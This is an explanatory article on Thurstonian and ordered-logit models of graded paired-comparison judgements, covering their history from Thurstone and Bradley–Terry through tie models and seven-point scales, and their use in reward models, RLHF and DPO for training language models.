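# Ordered-logit and Thurstonian models of graded human judgements, and their use in modelling preference strength for AI training

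## Graded comparisons, latent utility and reward models

Ordered-logit and Thurstonian models are statistical models of graded judgements, in which a person compares two things and reports which is better and roughly by how much, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The models assume that there is a hidden difference in worth between the two items, that random noise alters this difference, and that the person's answer depends on which of a few ranges the result falls into. Psychologists and statisticians developed these models for sensations, foods and consumer goods. AI developers now collect the same kind of judgement about the output of language models and use it to train them.

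In February 2025, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gave two chatbots the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One produced tidy rhymed couplets about finding new joys every day. The other rhymed more loosely and played on the old story that a goldfish remembers for three seconds. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. A rater comparing the two might have seven grades to choose from: the first poem is much worse than the second, worse, slightly worse, about the same, slightly better, better, or much better.

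Real scales differ in length and in whether they allow a tie. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. For the roughly 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered raters six grades and no tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three answers that agreed best and rounded the result. The published data therefore include a seventh value, zero, which no rater could choose.

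### What a binary label leaves out

According to Lambert, almost everyone then discards the grade and trains only on which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected", so ratings of "slightly better" and "much better" are treated the same.

The direction of a preference is enough to choose which of two poems to show. Training is harder, because a change that improves some answers makes others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 held-out examples through one training run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, even as the overall loss fell. Someone, or some default, therefore has to determine which improvements justify which declines. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models compared on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B has better spelling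 and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A's improvement is worth far more. They also prove a general version: no algorithm given only binary choices can return the most preferred available model for every possible set of preferences. This is a worst-case theorem, so it leaves open how badly binary data performs on ordinary preferences.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies are a limited measure of preference strength. People should pick the better answer more reliably when it is much better, but the frequencies saturate. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling slip to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both comparisons come out close to 100%, so the frequencies can't show which preference is stronger. Preference datasets also tend to contain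 only one judgement per pair, which is too few to calculate a frequency. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would pay for the better response, over more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% more time per pair. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on binary labels. The test somewhat favours the payment data because it scores predictions of payments, but it does show that the amounts are more than noise.

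Grades only partly resolve the objection. Raters could mark both the medical correction and a merely solid edit "much better", and the top grade on a five-point scale need not be worth five times the bottom one.

Strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe an AI system choosing between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well and occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, and write g, m and c for the utilities of the good, mediocre and catastrophic outcomes. The risky action has the higher expected utility when

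0.9 (g − m) > 0.1 (m − c),

that is, when the step from mediocre to good is more than one ninth of the step from catastrophe to mediocre. Every sensible rater ranks the outcomes g, m, c in that order, and the ranking does not settle the choice. The warrant for averaging utilities in this way is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives a utility function from a few conditions on a person's preferences. Lambert doubts that raters meet essentially any of the conditions: their preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing. That is a real gap in the argument from risk. It explains why a developer would want strengths, and a rater may still have no stable ones to report.

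A less demanding use of graded comparisons is to generalise to pairs that the rater hasn't compared. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if a rater strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, the rater probably prefers B to C.

Grades may also help separate reliable labels from unreliable ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They took the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first answered "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had answered "slightly better". The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points even if the 75 answers are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences and kept 291 of 673 pairs with a clear direction. *Learning to summarize from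 human feedback* (2020), which used a much larger OpenAI dataset, supports keeping weak labels. It reports that low-confidence labels improved the model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. A model that gives weak labels less weight would avoid the need to choose between keeping and discarding them.

### The hidden difference and its cut-points

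Each response has a latent utility, an unobserved number representing its worth to a given rater. If the two responses have utilities u₁ and u₂, the utility difference is δ = u₁ − u₂. The sign of δ is the direction of the preference, and its size is the preference strength. The rater's impression on any one occasion differs slightly from δ, because their attention wanders or a particular phrase irritates them. The models therefore add random noise ε, centred on zero, so the impression is δ + ε.

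Six cut-points, a₁ < a₂ < … < a₆, divide the line of possible impressions into seven slots, one for each grade. Number the grades from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"). The rater gives grade j or a lower one exactly when δ + ε ≤ a_j, which is the same as ε ≤ a_j − δ. If F(t) is the probability that the noise is at most t, then

P(grade ≤ j) = F(a_j − δ),

and the probability of grade j itself is the difference between neighbouring values, F(a_j − δ) − F(a_{j−1} − δ), with a₀ = −∞ and a₇ = +∞. Statisticians call this a cumulative link model, and F is its link: the noise distribution that turns a utility difference into probabilities. With the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) as the link, the model is the ordered logit. With the normal distribution, which Louis Thurstone used for binary comparisons in 1927, it is the ordered probit. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond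 Binary Preferences*, use the same formula for AI responses and learn the cut-points from data.

This example uses a logistic link and cut-points at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which are evenly spaced for convenience, though the model does not require it. If the first goldfish poem is ahead by δ = 1, the chance of "much worse" is σ(−2.5 − 1) = σ(−3.5), about 2.9%. The chance of "worse" or "much worse" is σ(−1.5 − 1) = σ(−2.5), about 7.6%, so the chance of "worse" alone is about 4.7%. The other grades are calculated the same way, and the last column repeats the calculation for δ = 3.

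| Grade of the first response | Upper cut-point a_j | P(grade ≤ j), δ = 1 | P(grade = j), δ = 1 | P(grade = j), δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Much worse | −2.5 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 2. Worse | −1.5 | 7.6% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 3. Slightly worse | −0.5 | 18.2% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| 4. About the same | 0.5 | 37.8% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| 5. Slightly better | 1.5 | 62.2% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 6. Better | 2.5 | 81.8% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
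| 7. Much better | none | 100% | 18.2% | 62.2% |

At δ = 1 a single grade is weak evidence, because the rater puts the better poem ahead only 62% of the time and calls it worse 18% of the time. At δ = 3 the rater gives the top grade 62% of the time. A grade carries information about strength only under the assumption that the cut-points stay fixed as δ changes. If the rater's idea of "much better" shifted from one prompt to the next, the same grade would correspond to different utility differences.

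The binary case uses one cut-point, at zero. With logistic noise, the first response wins with probability 1 − σ(0 − δ) = σ(δ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives 73% for δ = 1 and 95% for δ = 3.

### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. Developers often build one from a language model that can already follow instructions, adding a final layer that outputs the score, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. The score is the network's estimate of latent utility, and the difference between two scores replaces δ.

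Training applies the Bradley–Terry model to each labelled pair. Let r_w be the score of the response the rater preferred and r_l the score of the other. The model gives the observed choice the probability σ(r_w − r_l), and maximum likelihood means making such probabilities as large as possible across the dataset. That amounts to minimising the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l),

averaged over all pairs. When the scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. The slope of the loss sets how hard one pair pushes the scores apart: 0.88 for the pair in the wrong order, 0.5 at equality, 0.12 for the pair already in the right order. The formula contains no grade, so "slightly better" and "much better" push equally hard from the same starting scores. It also contains nothing except a difference. Adding 10 to the score of every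 response to a prompt leaves the loss as it was.

The network still produces score differences of many sizes. With one binary label per pair, those sizes have to come from generalisation across pairs. For example, if raters choose the more detailed answer in nine out of ten similar comparisons, a score difference of about 2.2 fits their choices best. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same observation about standard practice.

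Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. In the usual sequence, developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then collect comparisons and train a reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. The last step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training produces y, and π_ref the same probability for the model as it stood at the start. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the constant β sets its weight. Without it the language model could wander into responses unlike anything the raters saw, where the scores are no longer accurate. Because this step averages scores over prompts, a difference of 4 on one prompt outweighs differences of 1 on three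 others. Preference strength enters the result here whether or not anyone measured it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the maximisation above: the best π is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

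where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) is very expensive, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting the remaining terms for r_w and r_l in the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an expression in the language model's own probabilities, which ordinary training can minimise directly. Only the direction of the preference enters, so standard DPO ignores grades as well.

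### Strength, certainty and agreement

A grade of "much better" can be read to mean that the rater sees a large difference, that the rater is sure of the answer, or that most people would give the same answer. One of these can easily be true without the others. A rater can be certain about a trivial difference, such as the spelling slip. A rater can also be unsure about a large one, as when someone without medical training knows that one of two treatments could be deadly but has little idea which.

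In 2020, OpenAI had raters use a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. For each rater, the researchers looked for the confidence level above which the rater's answers should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. On screen, such a scale closely resembles one for rating how much better a summary is.

In the latent-difference model, certainty depends on δ relative to the noise. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let the noise scale q vary from prompt to prompt, so that the first response wins with probability σ(δ/q). A difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a difference of 3 with a noise scale of 3 both give the first response a 73% chance of winning, so the two cases can't be distinguished from binary answers to that comparison, however many are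 collected.

The level of agreement among raters doesn't show how strongly each one prefers a response. If 62% prefer the first response, all the raters may have the same underlying preference, with δ = 0.5 and standard logistic noise, or 62% may firmly prefer the first and 38% just as firmly the second. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of noise but doesn't resolve real disagreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that using the most common answer from three raters, instead of a single rater's answer, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

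Raters are often divided in this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual answers in two datasets and found that raters preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after setting aside pairs where everyone had answered with a tie or a slight preference. Most of the conflicts they examined came from taste or from vague prompts. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and raters differed over which response they preferred. On 11% of all pairs in the first dataset and 15% in the second, each response had raters who found it significantly better than the other. Raters have strong but opposing preferences on those pairs, so a single δ near zero would describe none of them. The Bradley–Terry reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained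 gave divided pairs score gaps much like those of pairs on which raters agreed, rather than gaps near zero, even when the training data kept every rater's answer separate.

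## 1927 to 1952: Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure things that instruments can't, such as how good a child's handwriting is. His method only needs people to compare two items at a time and say which has more of the quality being measured. It works for lifted weights and shades of grey, and he argued that it works equally well for drawings, school compositions and opinions on public issues.

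### The discriminal process

Thurstone started from the fact that someone who sees the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always pick the same one, so a specimen can't produce a single fixed reaction. He called the reaction on a given occasion the discriminal process, a deliberately neutral name that left open whether the process is psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The most common reaction to a specimen marks its place on the scale, its latent utility u. The standard deviation of the reactions around that place is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, written s here. An ambiguous specimen, which looks fine one day and poor the next, has a large dispersion.

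Thurstone defined the scale so that the reactions to each item follow a normal distribution. He argued that no scale exists before the measurement, so one may space it in whatever way makes the reactions to an item normal. The definition can still fail, because the same spacing must also make the reactions to neighbouring items normal. He reported that assuming a rectangular distribution leads to gross mismatches with observed choices. He had no proof that the normal curve works best, and thought that such a proof might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

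The law itself takes two steps. On one occasion the two items evoke impressions with means u₁ and u₂, dispersions s₁ and s₂, and a correlation r between their deviations. The rater prefers the first item when its impression is the larger. The difference between two such impressions is itself normal, with mean u₁ − u₂ and variance s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

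P(first preferred) = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂) ).

Now let x₁₂ be the normal deviate of the observed proportion, meaning the value at which Φ equals that proportion. It is 0 for a proportion of 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1 for 84%. Solving for the distance gives the law of comparative judgment:

u₁ − u₂ = x₁₂ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂).

### Cases I to V

The experiment gives only x₁₂. If every pair had its own correlation, each new equation would add a new unknown, and no amount of data would be enough to solve for them all. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

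Case I applies the full equation to one observer who judges every pair many times, and assumes only that the correlation r is the same for all pairs. One item sets the origin and unit of the scale, so n items leave n − 1 utilities, n − 1 dispersions and one correlation to find. Each pair gives one equation, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. At least five items are needed, which give ten equations for nine unknowns.

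In Case II, a group of people replaces the single observer, and each person judges each pair once. The variation is now between people, so normality is an assumption and no longer true by definition. Thurstone thought the assumption safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Most preference data for AI training also come from groups, and the raters who divided over the long and short necklace answers are the kind of group he excluded.

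Case III assumes that the correlation r is zero, but two effects could make this wrong. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive. A strikingly good specimen can also make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be strong for weights and shades of grey but slight for complex things like handwriting.

Case IV adds the assumption that the dispersions are not very different, so that √(s₁² + s₂²) is close to 0.707(s₁ + s₂). Even when one dispersion is 50% larger than the other, the approximation is only 2% too low. This makes the equation linear, so a person could solve it without prohibitive labour. Thurstone predicted that this version would be the most useful.

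Case V makes all the dispersions equal. With that common dispersion as the unit, the law shrinks to

u₁ − u₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂.

Thurstone recommended it for coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. It became the usual choice all the same.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which equal proportions don't mean equal distances. Of three handwriting specimens, B has 1.5 times the dispersion of A, and C has 1.5 times the dispersion of B. B lies one A-dispersion above A, and C lies one B-dispersion above B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often. Case V would make the two steps equal because it assumes equal dispersions, but the step from B to C is 1.5 times as long.

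### A Case V scaling by hand

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reproduces data from a survey that asked 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Three of the universities are enough to show the method. The students preferred London to Paris by 186 to 91 and London to Milan by 221 to 56, with 26 undecided each time. They preferred Paris to Milan by 121 to 59, with 32 undecided and 91 who overlooked the question. The example here uses Cattelan's simplest treatment of undecided answers, which gives half to each side, instead of the models with ties that statisticians developed later.

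London then beats Paris in 199 of 303 answers, or 65.7%, for a normal deviate of 0.404. It beats Milan in 77.2%, for a deviate of 0.746, and Paris beats Milan in 64.6%, for a deviate of 0.375. If the model held exactly and there were no sampling error, the London–Paris and Paris–Milan deviates would add up to the London–Milan deviate. They add up to 0.779 rather than 0.746, so some compromise is necessary. The usual one is to write all the deviates in a square table and average each row.

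| | Against London | Against Paris | Against Milan | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | 0.404 | 0.746 | 0.383 |
| Paris | −0.404 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.010 |
| Milan | −0.746 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.374 |

The row means are the scale values. Only their differences matter, so Milan can serve as zero, which puts Paris at 0.364 and London at 0.757. These values imply that 65.3% of students prefer London to Paris, 77.6% London to Milan and 64.2% Paris to Milan, all within half a percentage point of the observed percentages. Cattelan fitted all six universities in the survey by maximum likelihood, which put Paris 0.321 and London 0.742 above Milan.

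Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that the row means are more than a convenient habit. Suppose one wants the utilities whose differences come closest to the observed deviates, in the sense of minimising

Σ [x_ij − (u_i − u_j)]²

over all pairs. Setting the derivative for each u_i to zero gives u_i minus the average utility on one side and the mean of row i on the other. The row means are therefore the least-squares solution.

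He also found that Case V holds under weaker assumptions than Thurstone's. If all the correlations equal some common value r, every difference has variance 2s²(1 − r), a constant that the choice of unit absorbs. Mosteller thought this a great relief, because it is easy to imagine attitude items having nearly equal correlations, but hard to imagine them having none. Unequal dispersions are a more serious problem. In the second part of the *Remarks*, Mosteller showed that one item with an aberrant dispersion ends up in the wrong place while the others keep their proper spacing.

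Pairs on which nearly all the judges agreed remained a problem. Thurstone had pointed out that a proportion of 0.99 fixes a distance much less reliably than one of 0.55. He weighted each proportion by the inverse of its squared standard error, which gives the 0.55 about nine times the influence of the 0.99 for the same number of judgements. The row means give every pair equal weight. Mosteller called the calculations needed to correct for this "unmercifully extensive", and the common practice in 1951 was to discard any deviate beyond about 2.

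### The same structure with logistic noise

Another line of work began with chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength W and assumed that

P(i beats j) = W_i / (W_i + W_j).

According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted this formula (historians' dates for his paper differ by a year). He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and tried the method on the New York chess tournament of 1924. Almost nobody followed up his work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of his paper, and the model was named after them.

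Bradley and Terry were interested in taste tests. One of their examples, given in Bradley (1982), *Paired Comparisons*, has two judges comparing roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, with five tastings of each pair. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, and the test for a difference between them gives a chi-square of 1.1 on two degrees of freedom, which is no real evidence of a difference. The test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.5, which chance would produce less than 2% of the time. As in Thurstone's split group, the average shows hardly any preference and resembles neither judge.

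To get from strengths to utilities, write W = e^u. Dividing the top and bottom of Zermelo's formula by W_i gives 1/(1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j))), which is the logistic function of the utility difference. Thurstone's Case V has Φ in the same place. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also show that it can come from Thurstone's own story about fluctuating impressions. Let the impression of item i fall below x with probability exp(−W_i e^(−x)), a skewed bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution. Item i wins when its impression exceeds that of j, and the probability of this is

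∫ exp(−W_j e^(−x)) · W_i e^(−x) exp(−W_i e^(−x)) dx = W_i / (W_i + W_j).

Each impression has Gumbel noise, and the difference between two impressions has logistic noise. One psychological interpretation is that an impression is the strongest of many small sensations, which for many common kinds of sensation tends to a Gumbel distribution, whereas their average would tend to a normal distribution.

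It would be hard to tell from choices which reading is right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. The normal model adds normal deviates instead, which gives 86.5%. Bradley compared choosing between the two models to choosing between logits and probits in biological assay, and Hamilton and colleagues likewise report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Thurstone had hoped that experiments would single out the normal curve, but that is hard to do from a table of proportions when another model predicts nearly the same values.

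The logistic version's main advantage was its simpler arithmetic. Given which items were compared with which, an item's total number of wins contains all the information in the data about its utility, and the maximum-likelihood strengths are those at which every item's expected wins equal its actual wins. Zermelo solved these equations by repeated substitution. Statisticians still study his procedure and its faster variants, as in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

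The model is also testable, since it describes all the pairs with one number per item. In Bradley's example of 372 comparisons among four versions of a food product, the misfit has a chi-square of 2.0 on two degrees of freedom, about what chance alone would produce. He found a good fit in most food and consumer research. Where the fit was poor, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

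### Why logit estimates are larger than probit ones

Calculating the row means from log-odds instead of normal deviates puts London 1.23 above Milan, compared with 0.757 in the normal model. The same students' choices give a larger difference because the logistic model assumes wider noise. SAS's *The PROBIT Procedure* lists the variance of the standard normal distribution as 1 and that of the standard logistic as π²/3, which is a standard deviation of 1.81. The difference therefore has to be about 1.81 times as large to produce the same choices.

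The usual factor of 1.8 comes from matching the standard deviations of the normal and logistic curves. This doesn't make the curves coincide, so the ratio for the universities is only 1.63. Near an even split, the ratio depends on the curves' slopes at the centre, which are 0.399 for the normal and 0.25 for the logistic, a ratio of 1.6. At a proportion of 95% the log-odds are 2.94 and the normal deviate is 1.64, a ratio of 1.8, and at 99% the ratio reaches 2.0. *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive* gives 1.7 as the single factor that minimizes the largest gap between the curves. So 1.8 is a fair conversion for data that include some lopsided pairs, but a little high for close contests.

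### Inconsistency as the ruler

Choices depend only on the ratio of a utility difference to the noise, so distances can be estimated only as multiples of the noise, and the unit is a convention. London's lead over Milan is 0.757 in Mosteller's unit, the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, and 1.07 in Thurstone's, the standard deviation of a single impression. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) defines one unit as the distance at which 75% of people prefer the same option, which makes the lead 1.12.

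More careful raters stretch the scale. If a group splits 75 to 25 on a pair and then judges carefully enough to halve its noise, the split becomes 91 to 9 and the measured distance doubles, even though nobody's liking for either item has grown. Two groups with identical tastes but different levels of care would therefore produce scales of different lengths, and a large gap on one can't be compared directly with a small gap on the other.

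If raters were perfectly careful, their choices could not be used to measure the distances between items at all. Mosteller noted that the weaker item must sometimes win for the scale to be more than a ranking. When everyone prefers the same item, the proportion is 100%, and its normal deviate and log-odds are both infinite. Nearly every rater would judge the spelling slip and the dangerous medical advice the same way, so both cases are close to this limit.

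When one item wins every comparison with another, that pair alone implies an infinite distance between them, but results from other pairs can sometimes make the estimate finite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example with three items and 30 answers per pair. The second item beats the first 27 times, the third beats the second 23 times, and the third beats the first all 30 times. The first two results have deviates of 1.28 and 0.73, which put the third item 2.01 above the first. At that distance, the third item would win 97.8% of single comparisons and would win all 30 about half the time. The unanimous result is therefore compatible with a finite distance, and maximum likelihood gives a finite estimate because it uses all the answers together.

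This gives finite estimates only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other at least once, a condition Hamilton and colleagues quote from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. An undefeated chess player, for example, gets an infinite strength. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, plain maximum likelihood made the distances between items too long on average, and discarding unanimous pairs, where every judge chose the same item, made them too short. Their estimates were more accurate when they added a prior, an assumption made in advance that very large distances are unlikely.

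### Stochastic transitivity

Both Case V and the Bradley–Terry model place every item on a single line, which restricts the choices they can describe. Under either model, if people prefer A to B at least half the time and B to C at least half the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call this strong stochastic transitivity. It holds because the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C, neither of which is negative, and a longer distance can't produce a smaller majority.

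The argument depends on equal noise. If A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with dispersions of 0.5, 0.5 and 3 and no correlation, raters prefer A to B 92% of the time and B to C 63% of the time, but A to C only 74% of the time. The strong condition fails, although the majorities still agree on the order A, B, C. Such a violation is therefore evidence against Case V but not against the idea of a hidden utility.

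The Vienna students' choices among six universities give little cause for concern. The universities form 20 triples, and 18 satisfy the condition when undecided answers are split evenly. The other two, which both include St. Gallen and Barcelona, fall short by about four percentage points, or roughly one standard error. The majority preferences contain no cycles.

A cycle of preferences would be a more serious problem, because no set of utilities can reproduce one, whatever the noise in Thurstone's equation. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example and report that critics have raised the same objection to reward models for language models. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk attribute intransitive preferences to items that have several aspects, with a different aspect prevailing in each comparison. For example, a rater might judge three answers on accuracy, brevity and tone.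 Answer A ranks first, second and third on these, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. If the rater prefers whichever answer ranks higher on two of the three, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when every member is consistent. If a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If each pair receives the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair.

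## 1952 to 1992: From ties to seven grades of preference

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model assume that raters always pick a winner, so they cannot represent answers such as "much better" or "about the same". In 1952, the year Bradley and Terry published, the statistician Henry Scheffé analysed graded answers by turning them into numbers and averaging them. His raters used a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to 3, that ran from a strong preference for one item, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other. Half of the raters judged each pair in one order and half in the reverse order, so that he could separate preference for an item from any advantage of coming first.

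*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes the simplest form of the method, which sets the average score of a pair equal to a difference in utility, u₁ − u₂, and finds the utilities by ordinary least squares.

For example, in a 1958 experiment, thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, and graded each of the ten pairs on a seven-point scale. The original article calls the ribbons carbon papers. The counts in the table are from Agresti's reprint. The last column, added here, gives the average score, which is positive when the secretaries favoured the first ribbon of the pair.

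| Pair | Strong for second | Moderate for second | Mild for second | No preference | Mild for first | Moderate for first | Strong for first | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.20 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 1.37 |
| 1, 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −0.70 |
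| 2, 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 2, 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −0.43 |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 2.03 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 4, 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1.33 |

Because every pair has 30 answers, the least-squares solution is again Mosteller's row mean, with average scores in place of normal deviates. Ribbon 3 leads the other four by 1.20, 0.70, 2.03 and 0.43. Adding these leads and dividing by five gives 0.87 for ribbon 3. The same calculation gives 0.25 for ribbon 5, 0.13 for ribbon 1, −0.18 for ribbon 2 and −1.08 for ribbon 4.

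The arithmetic is easy, but it rests on assumptions that the scale doesn't justify. The scores make the step from "mild" to "moderate" equal to the step from "no preference" to "mild", but the wording establishes only the order of the grades. Christensen (2016), in *Analysis of ordinal data with cumulative link models*, calls the approach in a sense overconfident, because it treats the data as holding more information than they do. The least-squares standard errors also assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for every pair, and scores that stop at 3 can't behave like that. The answers for ribbons 1 and 5, which are closely matched, have a standard deviation of about 2.0 grades, while those for ribbons 3 and 4 cluster near the top of the scale and have a standard deviation of about 1.2. Additivity also fails for large differences. If A leads B by an average of two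 grades and B leads C by two, A should lead C by four, but the scale stops at 3.

### A band in which the rater declares a tie

Statisticians who wanted to keep the hidden difference and its noise first added one extra answer, the tie. Glenn (1959), in *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, complained that existing methods forbade ties, ignored them, or divided them between the two items equally or at random. Forbidding ties in effect assumes that a judge can perceive every difference, however small.

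Dropping ties is defensible when the only question is whether two items differ. Bradley cites a 1952 result that the most powerful version of the sign test leaves ties out. But a company forecasting its market share needs to account for customers who don't care which brand they buy.

Glenn and his colleague Herbert David published their model in 1960. The judge receives an impression δ + ε, as in Thurstone's account, and declares a tie whenever it falls between −τ and τ. With F as the distribution of the noise, which they took to be normal,

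P(first preferred) = F(δ − τ),
P(second preferred) = F(−δ − τ),
P(tie) = F(δ + τ) − F(δ − τ).

So two cut-points, −τ and τ, separate three grades. Their method for estimating τ and δ by hand appears in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties* (Weng, 1960). Counting ties as wins for the first item gives an expected proportion of F(τ + δ), and counting them as wins for the second gives F(τ − δ). When both observed proportions are converted to normal deviates, half their sum estimates τ and half their difference estimates δ.

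In the Vienna survey, London's 186 wins over Paris and the 26 ties make up 70.0% of the 303 answers, which corresponds to a normal deviate of 0.524. Paris's 91 wins and the same ties make up 38.6%, which corresponds to a deviate of −0.290. Half the sum of the two deviates gives τ = 0.117, and half their difference gives δ = 0.407.

Cattelan fitted one τ to all six universities together by maximum likelihood and obtained 0.153, with London 0.432 above Paris. The fitted model gives London a 0.61 chance of winning, Paris 0.28 and no preference 0.11. When she split the undecided answers evenly instead, London's chance was 0.66, which agrees within rounding with 0.61 plus half of 0.11. The cut-point adds a prediction of how many students won't choose. Splitting the ties hardly changed the utilities, and London's lead over Paris was 0.421. Cattelan warns that results can differ more when ties are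 common, but in these data they make up only 11% of all answers.

Using a single τ for every pair does not fit the Vienna data. Barcelona is close to both Milan (a gap of 0.09) and St. Gallen (0.01) on the fitted scale, so the model predicts about 12% undecided for each pair. But 22% of students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, about five standard errors above the prediction, and only 8% had none between St. Gallen and Barcelona. Some later models let the cut-points depend on which items the rater is comparing.

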